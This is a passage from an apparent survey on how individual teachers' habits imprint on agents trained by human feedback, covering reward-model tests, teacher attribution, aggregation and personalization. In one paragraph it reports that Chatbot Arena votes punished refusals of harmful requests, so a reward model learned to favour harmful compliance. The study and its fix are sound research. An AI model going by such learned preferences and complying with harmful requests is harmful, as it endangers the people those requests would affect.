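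Adding a name label is a less reliable test than adding examples. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, predicted how individual annotators would label texts, for example by emotion. With one model, adding the annotator's identifier to the text lowered accuracy on the emotion dataset from 63 to 61 percent. When the model instead learned a list of numbers to represent each annotator, accuracy rose to 70 percent. The annotators clearly differed, but the model couldn't use a bare label. A label may therefore fail to help because of how the model uses it, not because the annotators are alike.

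### What InstructGPT's test across labellers showed

In 2022, OpenAI tested how well reward models for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, predicted the choices of labellers they had not been trained on. It divided its labellers into five groups and trained five reward models, each on the choices of four groups, then tested each model on the remaining group. It repeated the training with three random seeds. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by labellers in their training groups and 69.6 percent of choices by labellers in the held-out group.

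A gap of 2.8 points is small, and the reward models had little room to do better, since pairs of these labellers agreed only about 73 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the models did not depend heavily on particular members of the pool. But each model learned from about 30 people, which diluted any one person's habits, so we can infer little from this result about an agent with a single teacher.

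It is also weak evidence about people outside the pool. OpenAI chose about 40 contractors with a screening test, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the company tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. The labellers then followed the same instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. If all 40 had preferred confident answers, even wrong ones, the reward models would have learned this preference from four groups and predicted it correctly in the fifth, so the gap would have stayed small.

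OpenAI also recruited a separate set of labellers who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the original labellers did. This is better evidence of generality, but the new labellers came from the same suppliers, and people with different detailed tastes could still all prefer InstructGPT to a much less helpful model. A developer who wants to claim that an agent works for a particular group, such as nurses in Brazil, has to test it with members of that group.

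An easier version of the test uses stored choices and requires no new agents. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit of HelpSteer3, a more recent dataset in which annotators mark how strongly they prefer one answer. The audit hides one annotator's choice and checks whether it matches the others' choice, and whether it matches more often when their preferences are strong. It uses a pair of answers only if all the other annotators agree, so it is good at finding a lone dissenter. However, it leaves out pairs that divide the annotators more evenly, which are also useful for measuring an imprint.

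### Looking for the cause of a gap

Many things other than a teacher's habits can make an agent seem to resemble its teacher, or make it do worse with other people.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The starting agent already resembled the teacher | Run the same comparison on the starting agent |
| The teacher's choices are close to what most agents do | Compare with agents that other people trained |
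| Teachers gave different amounts of feedback or saw different cases | Retrain on equal amounts of feedback about the same cases |
| The equipment differed, such as the camera or speech recognizer | Have the teachers swap equipment |
| One person's cases are harder | Add a few of them to the training data |
| A teacher was tired or upset during training | Compare feedback from different days and from the start and end of sessions |
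| The teacher wanted the agent to copy the behaviour | Ask the teacher, before showing them the results |

Tiredness and distress are easy to overlook. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work, such as reviewing violent content, could change which answers people prefer. If this affected a whole team in the same way, it would act as a shared bias. They have not yet shown that this happens, and it would be hard to check in most existing datasets, which rarely record how long people had been working or what they had seen before. Anyone collecting new feedback can easily record both.

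After ruling out the obvious alternatives, the tester needs to identify which habit the agent learned. Several recent tools search for habits in preference data (records of which of two answers a person chose).

*Starting from a list of traits.* Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, describe a toolkit that tests for traits such as length, politeness and confidence. For each pair, a language model decides which answer shows more of the trait, and the toolkit compares its decisions with the person's choices:

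strength = relevance × (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait differs, and agreement is how often the teacher chose the answer with more of the trait in those pairs. Suppose one answer is clearly longer in 80 percent of pairs and the teacher picks the longer one in 65 percent of those. The strength is 0.8 × 0.15/0.5 = 0.24. A strength of zero means that length does not predict the teacher's choices, and a negative strength means that the teacher prefers short answers.

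In the MultiPref dataset, the strength of the preference for longer answers was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of choices by experts, 0.37 in both sets by non-experts, and 0.38 for the language model GPT-4 Turbo. All the groups preferred longer answers, so a list of their favourite traits would look much the same, even though length mattered more to some groups than to others.

The toolkit can also measure traits in a model's answers, so a developer can look for the same trait in the teacher's choices, the starting agent's answers and the trained agent's answers. If the teacher favours long answers and the agent's answers became longer during training, the teacher's preference may well be the cause, but this is only a correlation. The teacher may have been choosing answers for their detail, and detailed answers are usually longer.

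*Discovering traits from the data.* A fixed list cannot reveal a habit that nobody thought to include. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of choices into a short list of written principles, which people can read for signs of bias. Movva and colleagues' program converts each answer in a pair into numbers that represent its meaning, subtracts one set of numbers from the other, and finds 32 features that account for most of the differences. A language model describes each feature in words, based on examples. The program then estimates how each feature affects people's choices after allowing for length.

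To find out where people differ, they let the effect of a feature vary between annotators:

probability of choosing answer 1 = σ(α + βₐ × z + γ × ℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature answer 1 has than answer 2, ℓ is how much longer answer 1 is, and βₐ is the effect of the feature on annotator a. The constant α is any general preference for answer 1, γ is the effect of length, and σ converts the total into a probability. If βₐ is about the same for all annotators, the feature reflects a shared taste, but if βₐ varies widely, the feature is a good one to check for an imprint.

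In Community Alignment, annotators' preferences varied most on whether an answer used paragraphs or bulleted lists, almost twice as much as on any other feature. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18 percent preferred paragraphs. A test for imprints could therefore include pairs of answers with the same content in the two formats.

The clearest way to show that feedback caused a habit is to change the suspect part of the feedback and train again. Movva and colleagues did this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where people tended to vote against answers that refused a request, even when the request was harmful. A reward model trained on these votes chose the right answer to only 8.9 percent of a set of safety questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes that showed this tendency most strongly, a new reward model got 46.2 percent right,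 and its other abilities were about the same.

The same approach can test a suspected habit of one teacher. A tester can reverse or remove the choices that show the habit most strongly, retrain several copies of the agent, and measure the habit's imprint again. Another set of copies, trained after reversing the same number of choices at random, would show how much of the change comes from altering the data at all.

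### Recognizing a teacher from the agent's output

Sometimes people want to know who taught a finished agent, but the training records are missing. In chess, a personal model could identify its own player from 100 games. Recent tools attempt the reverse, starting from the trained agent to try to identify its teacher. Researchers have developed them for *distillation*, in which a language model learns from another model's text, so the teachers are models too.

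In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the outputs of one of five larger models at a time, then tried to identify the teacher. Comparing the texts for similarity worked little better than chance. Grammatical patterns, such as favoring certain sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives, identified the teacher about 50 to 70 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. A search for copied phrases could therefore miss a teacher whose influence shows mainly in sentence structure.

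Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, did much better by including an earlier version of the trained model in the comparison. They measured how well each version predicts a candidate teacher's text:

score = prediction error of the earlier version − prediction error of the trained version

Suppose training reduced a model's prediction error from 1.6 to 1.2 on candidate A's text, and from 1.1 to 1.0 on candidate B's. A is the likelier teacher, because the error fell by 0.4 for A and only 0.1 for B. Comparing only the trained model's errors would point to B instead, because B's text was already easier to predict before training.

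In experiments with three teachers and four candidates, this score identified the right teacher for all 19 trained models. Without the earlier version, it was right for 29 percent of one teacher's models and none of the other two teachers' models.

A program that always picks the best match will name someone even if the real teacher is not on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore accept a match only if the best candidate's lead over the second is clearly larger than a threshold set using known examples. The same candidate must pass this test on two separate sets of prompts.

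Neither project tested human teachers. The method might work for a person who taught an agent through writing or demonstrations, if enough of that person's other work is available. It would not work directly for someone who only gave scores, because there would be no text for the agent to predict.

### When there is only one teacher

With one teacher, there are no agents trained by other people and no arrangements to shuffle. Three other comparisons can partly replace them.

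The test needs *reference judges*, people who know the task and answer the same cases as the teacher but do not train the agent. The tester ranks the teacher and the judges by how often the agent agrees with each. If the agent is no more likely to agree with the teacher than with any judge, the teacher has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first when there are 19 judges. With only four judges, the chance is 1 in 5, so ranking first is weak evidence that the agent has taken on the teacher's habits. The judges should resemble the teacher in experience and background, because otherwise the agent may agree with the teacher more often only because the teacher is more skilled.

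*Compare with the untrained base model.* Even with many judges, the agent may have resembled the teacher from the start. Suppose it agrees with the teacher on 74 percent of disputed cases and with the judges on 66 percent, while the base model's figures were 70 and 66 percent. The change due to training is then:

(74 − 66) − (70 − 66) = 4 points

Half of the apparent imprint was there before the teacher gave any feedback. Testing whether the other half is more than chance still requires several copies of the trained agent.

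Having the teacher answer the same cases again after a few weeks, without seeing their earlier answers, shows how much agreement is possible. If the teacher gives the same answer 85 percent of the time and is equally reliable on every case, an agent that always gave the teacher's more common answer would match about 92 percent of their choices. (The teacher gives the more common answer with probability q, and q² + (1 − q)² = 0.85 gives q ≈ 0.92.) An agent can therefore agree with the teacher more often than the teacher agrees with their own earlier answers.

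Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend varying the retest as well. Rewording a question without changing its meaning shows whether the teacher responds to the wording, and swapping the order of two answers shows whether the teacher favours whichever comes first. When the researchers excluded highly inconsistent annotators from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 percent of the prompts. That doesn't prove the new verdicts were better, because people may also be inconsistent about hard questions.

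Retesting the teacher won't reveal a consistent misunderstanding or a blind spot, because the teacher will give the same answers each time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. To find this kind of error, the developer can ask the teacher to explain a few choices, especially those where most of the reference judges disagreed with the teacher.

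## Choosing between one teacher, several and a crowd

Adding teachers dilutes each one's habits. How much this helps depends on how large those habits are compared with the errors all the teachers share.

### What averaging removes

Suppose n teachers give equal numbers of signals on the same case, N signals in total, and a program averages them. Each signal consists of the target, the shared bias, the teacher's idiosyncrasy and noise, so the average is:

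average = target + shared bias + mean of n idiosyncrasies + mean of N noise terms

The last three terms are the error. Squaring their sum gives the square of each term plus products of different terms. If the idiosyncrasies and the noise are independent and average zero across the pool, the expected value of these products is zero. The mean of n independent quantities has 1/n of the variance of a single one, so:

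expected squared error = shared bias² + idiosyncrasy variance/n + noise variance/N

The table uses invented values: a shared bias of 0.3, an idiosyncrasy variance of 0.36, a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 labels in total.

| Teachers | From shared bias | From idiosyncrasy | From noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.001 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.127 |
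| 100 | 0.09 | 0.0036 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

The error never falls below 0.09, however many teachers are added. The first few additional teachers reduce it most, and they help more than additional labels do. Ten people who give one label each have an expected error of 0.09 + 0.036 + 0.1 = 0.226, half that of one person who gives 1,000 labels.

After about ten teachers, reducing the shared bias lowers the error more than adding teachers does. Halving the bias to 0.15, for example by giving every teacher a better camera view, would bring the error with ten teachers down to 0.060. With the old view, the error would still be 0.095 even with a hundred teachers.

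The first row describes a teacher picked at random, but some teachers are much more accurate. If the idiosyncrasies follow a bell curve, about a third of this pool have a total steady error smaller than 0.3, because their personal habit offsets part of the shared bias. With enough labels, any one of them would be more accurate than the whole crowd. But their signals look no more correct than anyone else's, so finding them requires cases with known answers.

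### When a few people give most of the feedback

If teacher i supplies a share wᵢ of the labels, the idiosyncrasy variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared shares instead of by 1/n. A pool with unequal shares therefore behaves like a smaller pool with equal ones:

effective number of teachers = 1/(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Suppose one person gives half the labels and fifty others give 1 percent each. The squared shares sum to 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255, so these 51 people count as about four equal contributors. With the values above, their expected error is 0.183, compared with 0.098 for 51 equal contributors.

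When people decide for themselves how much to teach an agent, they tend to contribute unequally. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, train a chat agent. Every few minutes, the agent chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Anyone could reward or punish it, and playful commands such as "hug" and "spank" counted as weaker feedback. Between May and October 2000, 254 users gave feedback a total of 3,171 times. Of these users, 218 gave feedback no more than 20 times each, while one, User M, gave it 594 times.

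If the program had pooled all the feedback, User M would have supplied 19 percent of it. Even if the other 253 users had supplied equal shares of the rest, the pool would have been equivalent to one with only about 27 equal contributors.

Isbell and colleagues expected a few users to do most of the training, so Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. User M liked "roll calls", a word game in which people join in with a slogan. Two of Cobot's nine actions were roll calls, so an even choice among the actions would produce one 22 percent of the time. M's policy chose one 99 percent of the time. User S, who gave feedback on 69 occasions, preferred remarks about the social scene, and S's policy chose them 38 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for an even choice. For most users, the policy stayed close to an even choice because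 they gave too little feedback or showed no consistent preference.

Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards M's taste when M was present and became more even when M left, so an active user could shape Cobot a great deal, but mainly while present. If Cobot had simply averaged across users, M's arrival among nine users without preferences would have raised the share of roll calls from 22 to about 30 percent.

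The formula assumes that the users' habits were independent, and they may not have been. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that people who had been ignoring Cobot began to use it when they saw others doing so. If teachers also copy one another's way of giving feedback, each additional teacher removes less of the error than the formula predicts.

### Weighting teachers by reliability

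A plain average treats careful and careless teachers alike. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, describe a program that works out how far to trust each one:

1. Each trainer says whether the agent's latest action was the best one available.
2. The program combines the answers into a verdict, which becomes the agent's reward.
3. Trainers who agreed with the verdict gain trust and the others lose it. The change is larger when the program is more confident of the verdict.
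4. If the same situation and action come up again, the program reuses the earlier answers or, if they leave much doubt, asks again.

The trust in a trainer who has built up an amount a of agreement and d of disagreement is:

trust = (a + 1)/(a + d + 2)

Trust starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.75 when, for example, a = 8 and d = 2. The program treats it as the chance that the trainer's next answer is right. Suppose one trainer with a trust of 0.9 approves of an action and two trainers, each with a trust of 0.6, disapprove. The chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the action was good and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it was bad. The action therefore has an 80 percent chance of being good, although most trainers rejected it. Early on, when trust rests on little evidence, the program relies more on a weighted vote, in which this action would get only 0.9/2.1, or 43 percent,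 of the vote.

Guo and colleagues compared their method with learning from a single trainer. Agents had to cross a grid with dangerous squares, guided by simulated trainers who gave correct answers 70 percent of the time on average. The agents reached about 90 percent of the best solution with five trainers, compared with about 70 percent with one trainer.

This is weaker evidence for several teachers than it seems. The trainers' mistakes were random, so they didn't reflect habits or a shared bias. Five trainers also gave more feedback than one. An unweighted majority vote of five independent people, each right 70 percent of the time, is right 84 percent of the time. Weighting helped most when trainers differed widely in reliability. When all the trainers were equally reliable, but right less than about 75 percent of the time, unweighted voting did slightly better.

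Weighting trainers by how well they agree with the group's verdict can also strengthen a shared blind spot, because the trainers produce that verdict themselves. Suppose four of five trainers watch a robot from the front and cannot see its elbow knock over a cup. The fifth stands behind the robot, sees the cup fall and objects. The verdict goes against the fifth trainer, who loses trust, so their next objection counts for less.

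Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show how deep this problem goes. Their method learns one reward model R for everyone and a trust value αₖ for each teacher k:

probability that teacher k prefers clip 1 to clip 2 = σ(αₖ × (R₁ − R₂))

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. A teacher whose choices fit the reward model gets a positive trust value, one who chooses at random gets a value near zero, and one who consistently chooses the worse clip gets a negative value, so their choices count in reverse. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the choices alone cannot show which group of teachers is right. The method therefore has to assume that most teachers are reliable. With that assumption, it picked the correct sign in about 99 percent of settings in the researchers' simulations.

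Developers can break the circle by mixing in some cases whose answers they know from another source, and basing trust on those.

### How weighting treats a minority

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people who chose between pairs of clips of a walking robot. Most members made mistakes on 15 to 40 percent of the pairs. The program gives more weight to people whose choices are more closely correlated with everyone else's. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90 percent of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. In nearly all crowds, its labels were also more accurate than those of the best single member, though this comparison doesn't measure how well agents trained on the labels perform.

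The same weights can reveal disagreement about what the robot should do. In another test, 11 simulated people wanted a hopping robot to move forward fast and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the larger group's weights were above about zero and the smaller group's were below. In a crowd of 150, the program identified a minority of 40 without prior information that one existed. When it combined each group's votes separately, about 1 percent of the minority's labels and none of the majority's were wrong.

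In a single combined vote, a negative weight counts a person's choice in reverse. If a program cannot distinguish people with a different goal from people with consistently bad judgment, it will treat the votes of people who want high jumps as a reason to avoid jumping. Developers should therefore check the weights and talk to the people with negative ones before combining the votes.

The timing of the check also matters. Later in training, when the robot could run and jump well, the two groups preferred the same clips and the program no longer detected a minority. This could mean that the agent serves both groups, but a check limited to clips they agree on would miss a conflict that appears elsewhere.

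Each person also has to judge every pair, which is expensive with a real crowd. Ordinary feedback projects divide the pairs among people, which may leave too little overlap to estimate the weights.

### Choosing which teacher to ask

When some teachers cost more than others, a program can save money by deciding whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the program knows each teacher's error rate in advance. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate that rate and also lets the program decide at each step whether to ask anyone. As in Lang and colleagues' theory, each teacher has a reliability β and picks the better of two items with a probability of σ(β × difference in value). A less accurate teacher is sometimes more informative. With β = 0.5, a teacher picks the better item 62 percent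 of the time when the values differ by 1 and 88 percent of the time when they differ by 4. The program can infer the size of the difference from these rates, while a perfect teacher gives the same answer in both cases. This works only if the program has a good estimate of β and the teacher's mistakes become rarer as the difference grows.

In the main test, a program had to recommend conferences to a student and could ask three simulated professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. Programs that chose their professor earned more than programs that were assigned one at random, which usually failed to identify the best conference. Choosing was especially valuable in this setting because two of the professors were so unreliable. One had a β of 0 and answered at random. Another had a β of 0.01 and would pick a paper worth 8 over one worth 5 only about 51 percent of the time. Much of the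 benefit may have come from avoiding these two.

Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in accuracy and cost. If teachers have different goals, choosing a teacher also means choosing a goal. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates how reliable each trainer is and also selects which behaviour to ask about, requesting feedback only where the agent is very uncertain. It was tested with simulated feedback. The method would also rarely ask about a bad habit if the agent was confident in it.

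A selection rule can also undo the benefit of having several teachers. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) let a learner consult five simulated teachers on how to cross a grid, each trained on the same task with different rewards. The learner always consulted the teacher with the highest total of past rewards, which was the "conservative" one 93.16 percent of the time. This made the effective number of teachers about 1.2.

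Mesto and Cruz conclude that learners prefer cautious, consistent teachers. They suggest that the conservative teacher's small penalty for each step gave it an early lead, which then grew. Their own settings don't fit this explanation:

| Teacher | Reward for reaching the goal | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | 0.1 |
| Low penalty | 10 | 0.01 |
| Balanced | 10 | 0.1 |
| High penalty | 10 | 1.0 |
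| Conservative | 5 | 0.05 |

The low-penalty teacher had a smaller penalty and a larger reward than the conservative one, but the learner rarely chose it. The conservative teacher's two values are exactly half those of the balanced teacher, and halving every reward and penalty does not change which route is best, so these values do not make its advice more cautious. The teachers also differed in where they had started practising and how much they had explored, which may have affected the result. The experiment is better evidence that a rule based on running totals can keep choosing the same teacher than that learners favour caution. Anyone who uses such a rule should log how often it picks each teacher and calculate the effective number of teachers.

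### Using a crowd to guide exploration

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, reduced the harm from bad feedback by using it only to guide a robot's exploration. People saw two situations and clicked on the one closer to a goal, such as opening a microwave and two cabinets in a simulated kitchen. The program used their answers to choose where the robot should explore next. The robot then learned from its own attempts, by treating whatever situation it had reached as if that had been the goal. Wrong answers slowed the robot down by sending it in unhelpful directions, but it was not trained to maximize a score based on them. In simulations with very noisy answers, the robot still learned the task.

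One kitchen robot learned from 2,678 labels given by 109 people, and another from 1,670 labels given by 4 people. The robot taught by the larger group learned better. The researchers cautiously conclude that the greater variety did no harm. It is unclear whether variety helped, because the larger group also gave 60 percent more labels.

One annotator was enough for each of two real-robot tasks. After training on five imperfect demonstrations of each task, a robot learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 labels and to draw the letter U with 150. Nobody tested whether the robot would have learned different behavior from another annotator. An annotator's habits could affect which route the robot explores, and therefore which one it learns, even if they don't change the goal.

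### What a larger crowd does not fix

The 109 annotators were all acquaintances of the researchers and their collaborators. They came from 13 countries, but about 41 percent lived in the United States and 30 percent in Spain, and almost half were between 18 and 24. Any habit common in these circles would remain in the average as a shared bias. This would matter for judging whether an answer is polite, though it may not matter much for judging whether a microwave is open.

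Some datasets of conversations with language models include a wider range of people. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment has participants from five. Both record who made each choice, so researchers can look for differences between people that an average would hide. But even a varied group will reveal few disagreements about values if the answers they choose between differ mostly in tone and style, as those in PRISM do.

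Instructions can pass one person's habits on to everyone in the crowd. In the kitchen experiment, all the annotators read the same list of doors to open and watched the same video of a successful attempt. If another order would have worked equally well, they would probably still have favoured the one in the video. Adding more people who watch the same video cannot reveal this preference. Whoever writes the instructions is in effect a teacher whose influence does not shrink as the crowd grows. To detect such a preference, two people could independently write instructions, each for half of the crowd, and then compare the answers of the two halves.

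Pooling can also fail when people simply have different preferences. Suppose 60 percent of users want a two-line answer and 40 percent want forty lines. A majority vote gives everyone two lines. Averaging the ideal lengths gives everyone 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 40 = 17.2 lines, which suits neither group. Likewise, an agent that always followed the majority in Community Alignment would never write paragraphs for the people who prefer them to lists.

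Freedman and colleagues point out that three influential projects modelled all their feedback as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 percent of the time. They also cite a proof that no single model of this kind can represent a mixture of different teachers.

### How much a personal model gains

If pooling hides real differences between people, a model should predict choices better when it has information about who is choosing. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several personalized reward models with a pooled one on choices by real people. The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred option. For Reddit summaries, the models had 100 labelled examples per user. For Chatbot Arena, they had 25 labelled pairs for each user in the original training and 12 for each new user.

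| Model | Reddit summaries | Chatbot Arena, original users | Chatbot Arena, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 63.2% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| GPO | 63.8% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| LoRe | 65.3% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| MRM | 70.0% | 80.7% | 77.2% |
| PerSPL | 70.7% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chat, where two of the four personalized models did worse with new users than the pooled model did. Results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of about 1 to 5 points. PerSPL had the additional advantage of learning from a large set of unrated answers, so its lead over the pooled model does not come from personal information alone.

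Other studies disagree about whether personalization helps. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, offers a theoretical condition for when it can work efficiently. The theory assumes that everyone judges answers by the same features but weights them differently:

reward for user i = λᵢ₁ × feature 1 + λᵢ₂ × feature 2 + …

The program has to learn both the features and each user's weights λ. Kang proves that its total error stays bounded only if the users' weights together cover every direction in which a mistake about the features could change someone's best answer. Otherwise, in the worst case, the total keeps growing, though ever more slowly.

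For example, suppose every user values accuracy exactly twice as much as warmth. Their choices then reveal the combined score but not how much accuracy and warmth each contribute, no matter how many users there are. Adding a few users with other priorities would make it possible to tell the two contributions apart. In Kang's simulation, ten users with varied weights on ten features were enough to nearly stop the errors. The proof also assumes that each user has one clearly best answer, which real users often don't.

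For personalization, the range of tastes among annotators matters more than the number of annotators. A developer who can afford 50 more should look for people who are likely to disagree with the existing ones.

### Choosing by task

If a task has one right answer, such as whether a program works or a robot has grasped an object, it is best to measure the result directly. When that is impossible, about ten people judging independently will remove most individual quirks, provided that no one contributes much more than an equal share of the judgments. They should differ in what they can see and what they know, because otherwise they can't catch one another's blind spots. Testing them on cases with known answers shows whom to trust. If one expert turns out to have a smaller consistent error than the whole pool, that expert should teach alone and the others should check samples of the agent's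 work.

Tasks with *many acceptable styles* need a different approach, because teachers who disagree may all be right. Averaging two good robot movements can produce a collision, and averaging two good writing styles can produce one that nobody likes. If any style will do, one competent teacher is usually best, since their habits do no harm and their examples are consistent. The developer should still ask other people to look for real mistakes. If the style matters to users, the developer should check whether the teachers fall into groups. Each group can then train its own version, and users can pick the one they prefer.

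An agent with *one user to serve* should learn that user's tastes from the user, because what counts as idiosyncrasy in a crowd is part of the target here. A pooled model is still a useful starting point. In the simple model above, if a large pool provides the first guess and the user has given m signals on a case, the best estimate gives the user's own average this weight:

weight on the user = idiosyncrasy variance/(idiosyncrasy variance + noise variance/m)

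With a variance of 0.36 between people and 1 in each signal, the weight on the user's own feedback is 52 percent after 3 signals, 81 percent after 12 and 90 percent after 25. The less people differ, the more signals it takes before the user's own feedback should outweigh the pool's. In practice, a user's feedback is spread over many kinds of request, so the agent may have enough of it in one area and have to rely on the pool in another.

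This weighting should apply only to matters of taste. If a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, 25 more signals from that user don't make the belief any truer. On questions of fact and safety, an agent needs outside teachers or measurements, even if it has only one user.
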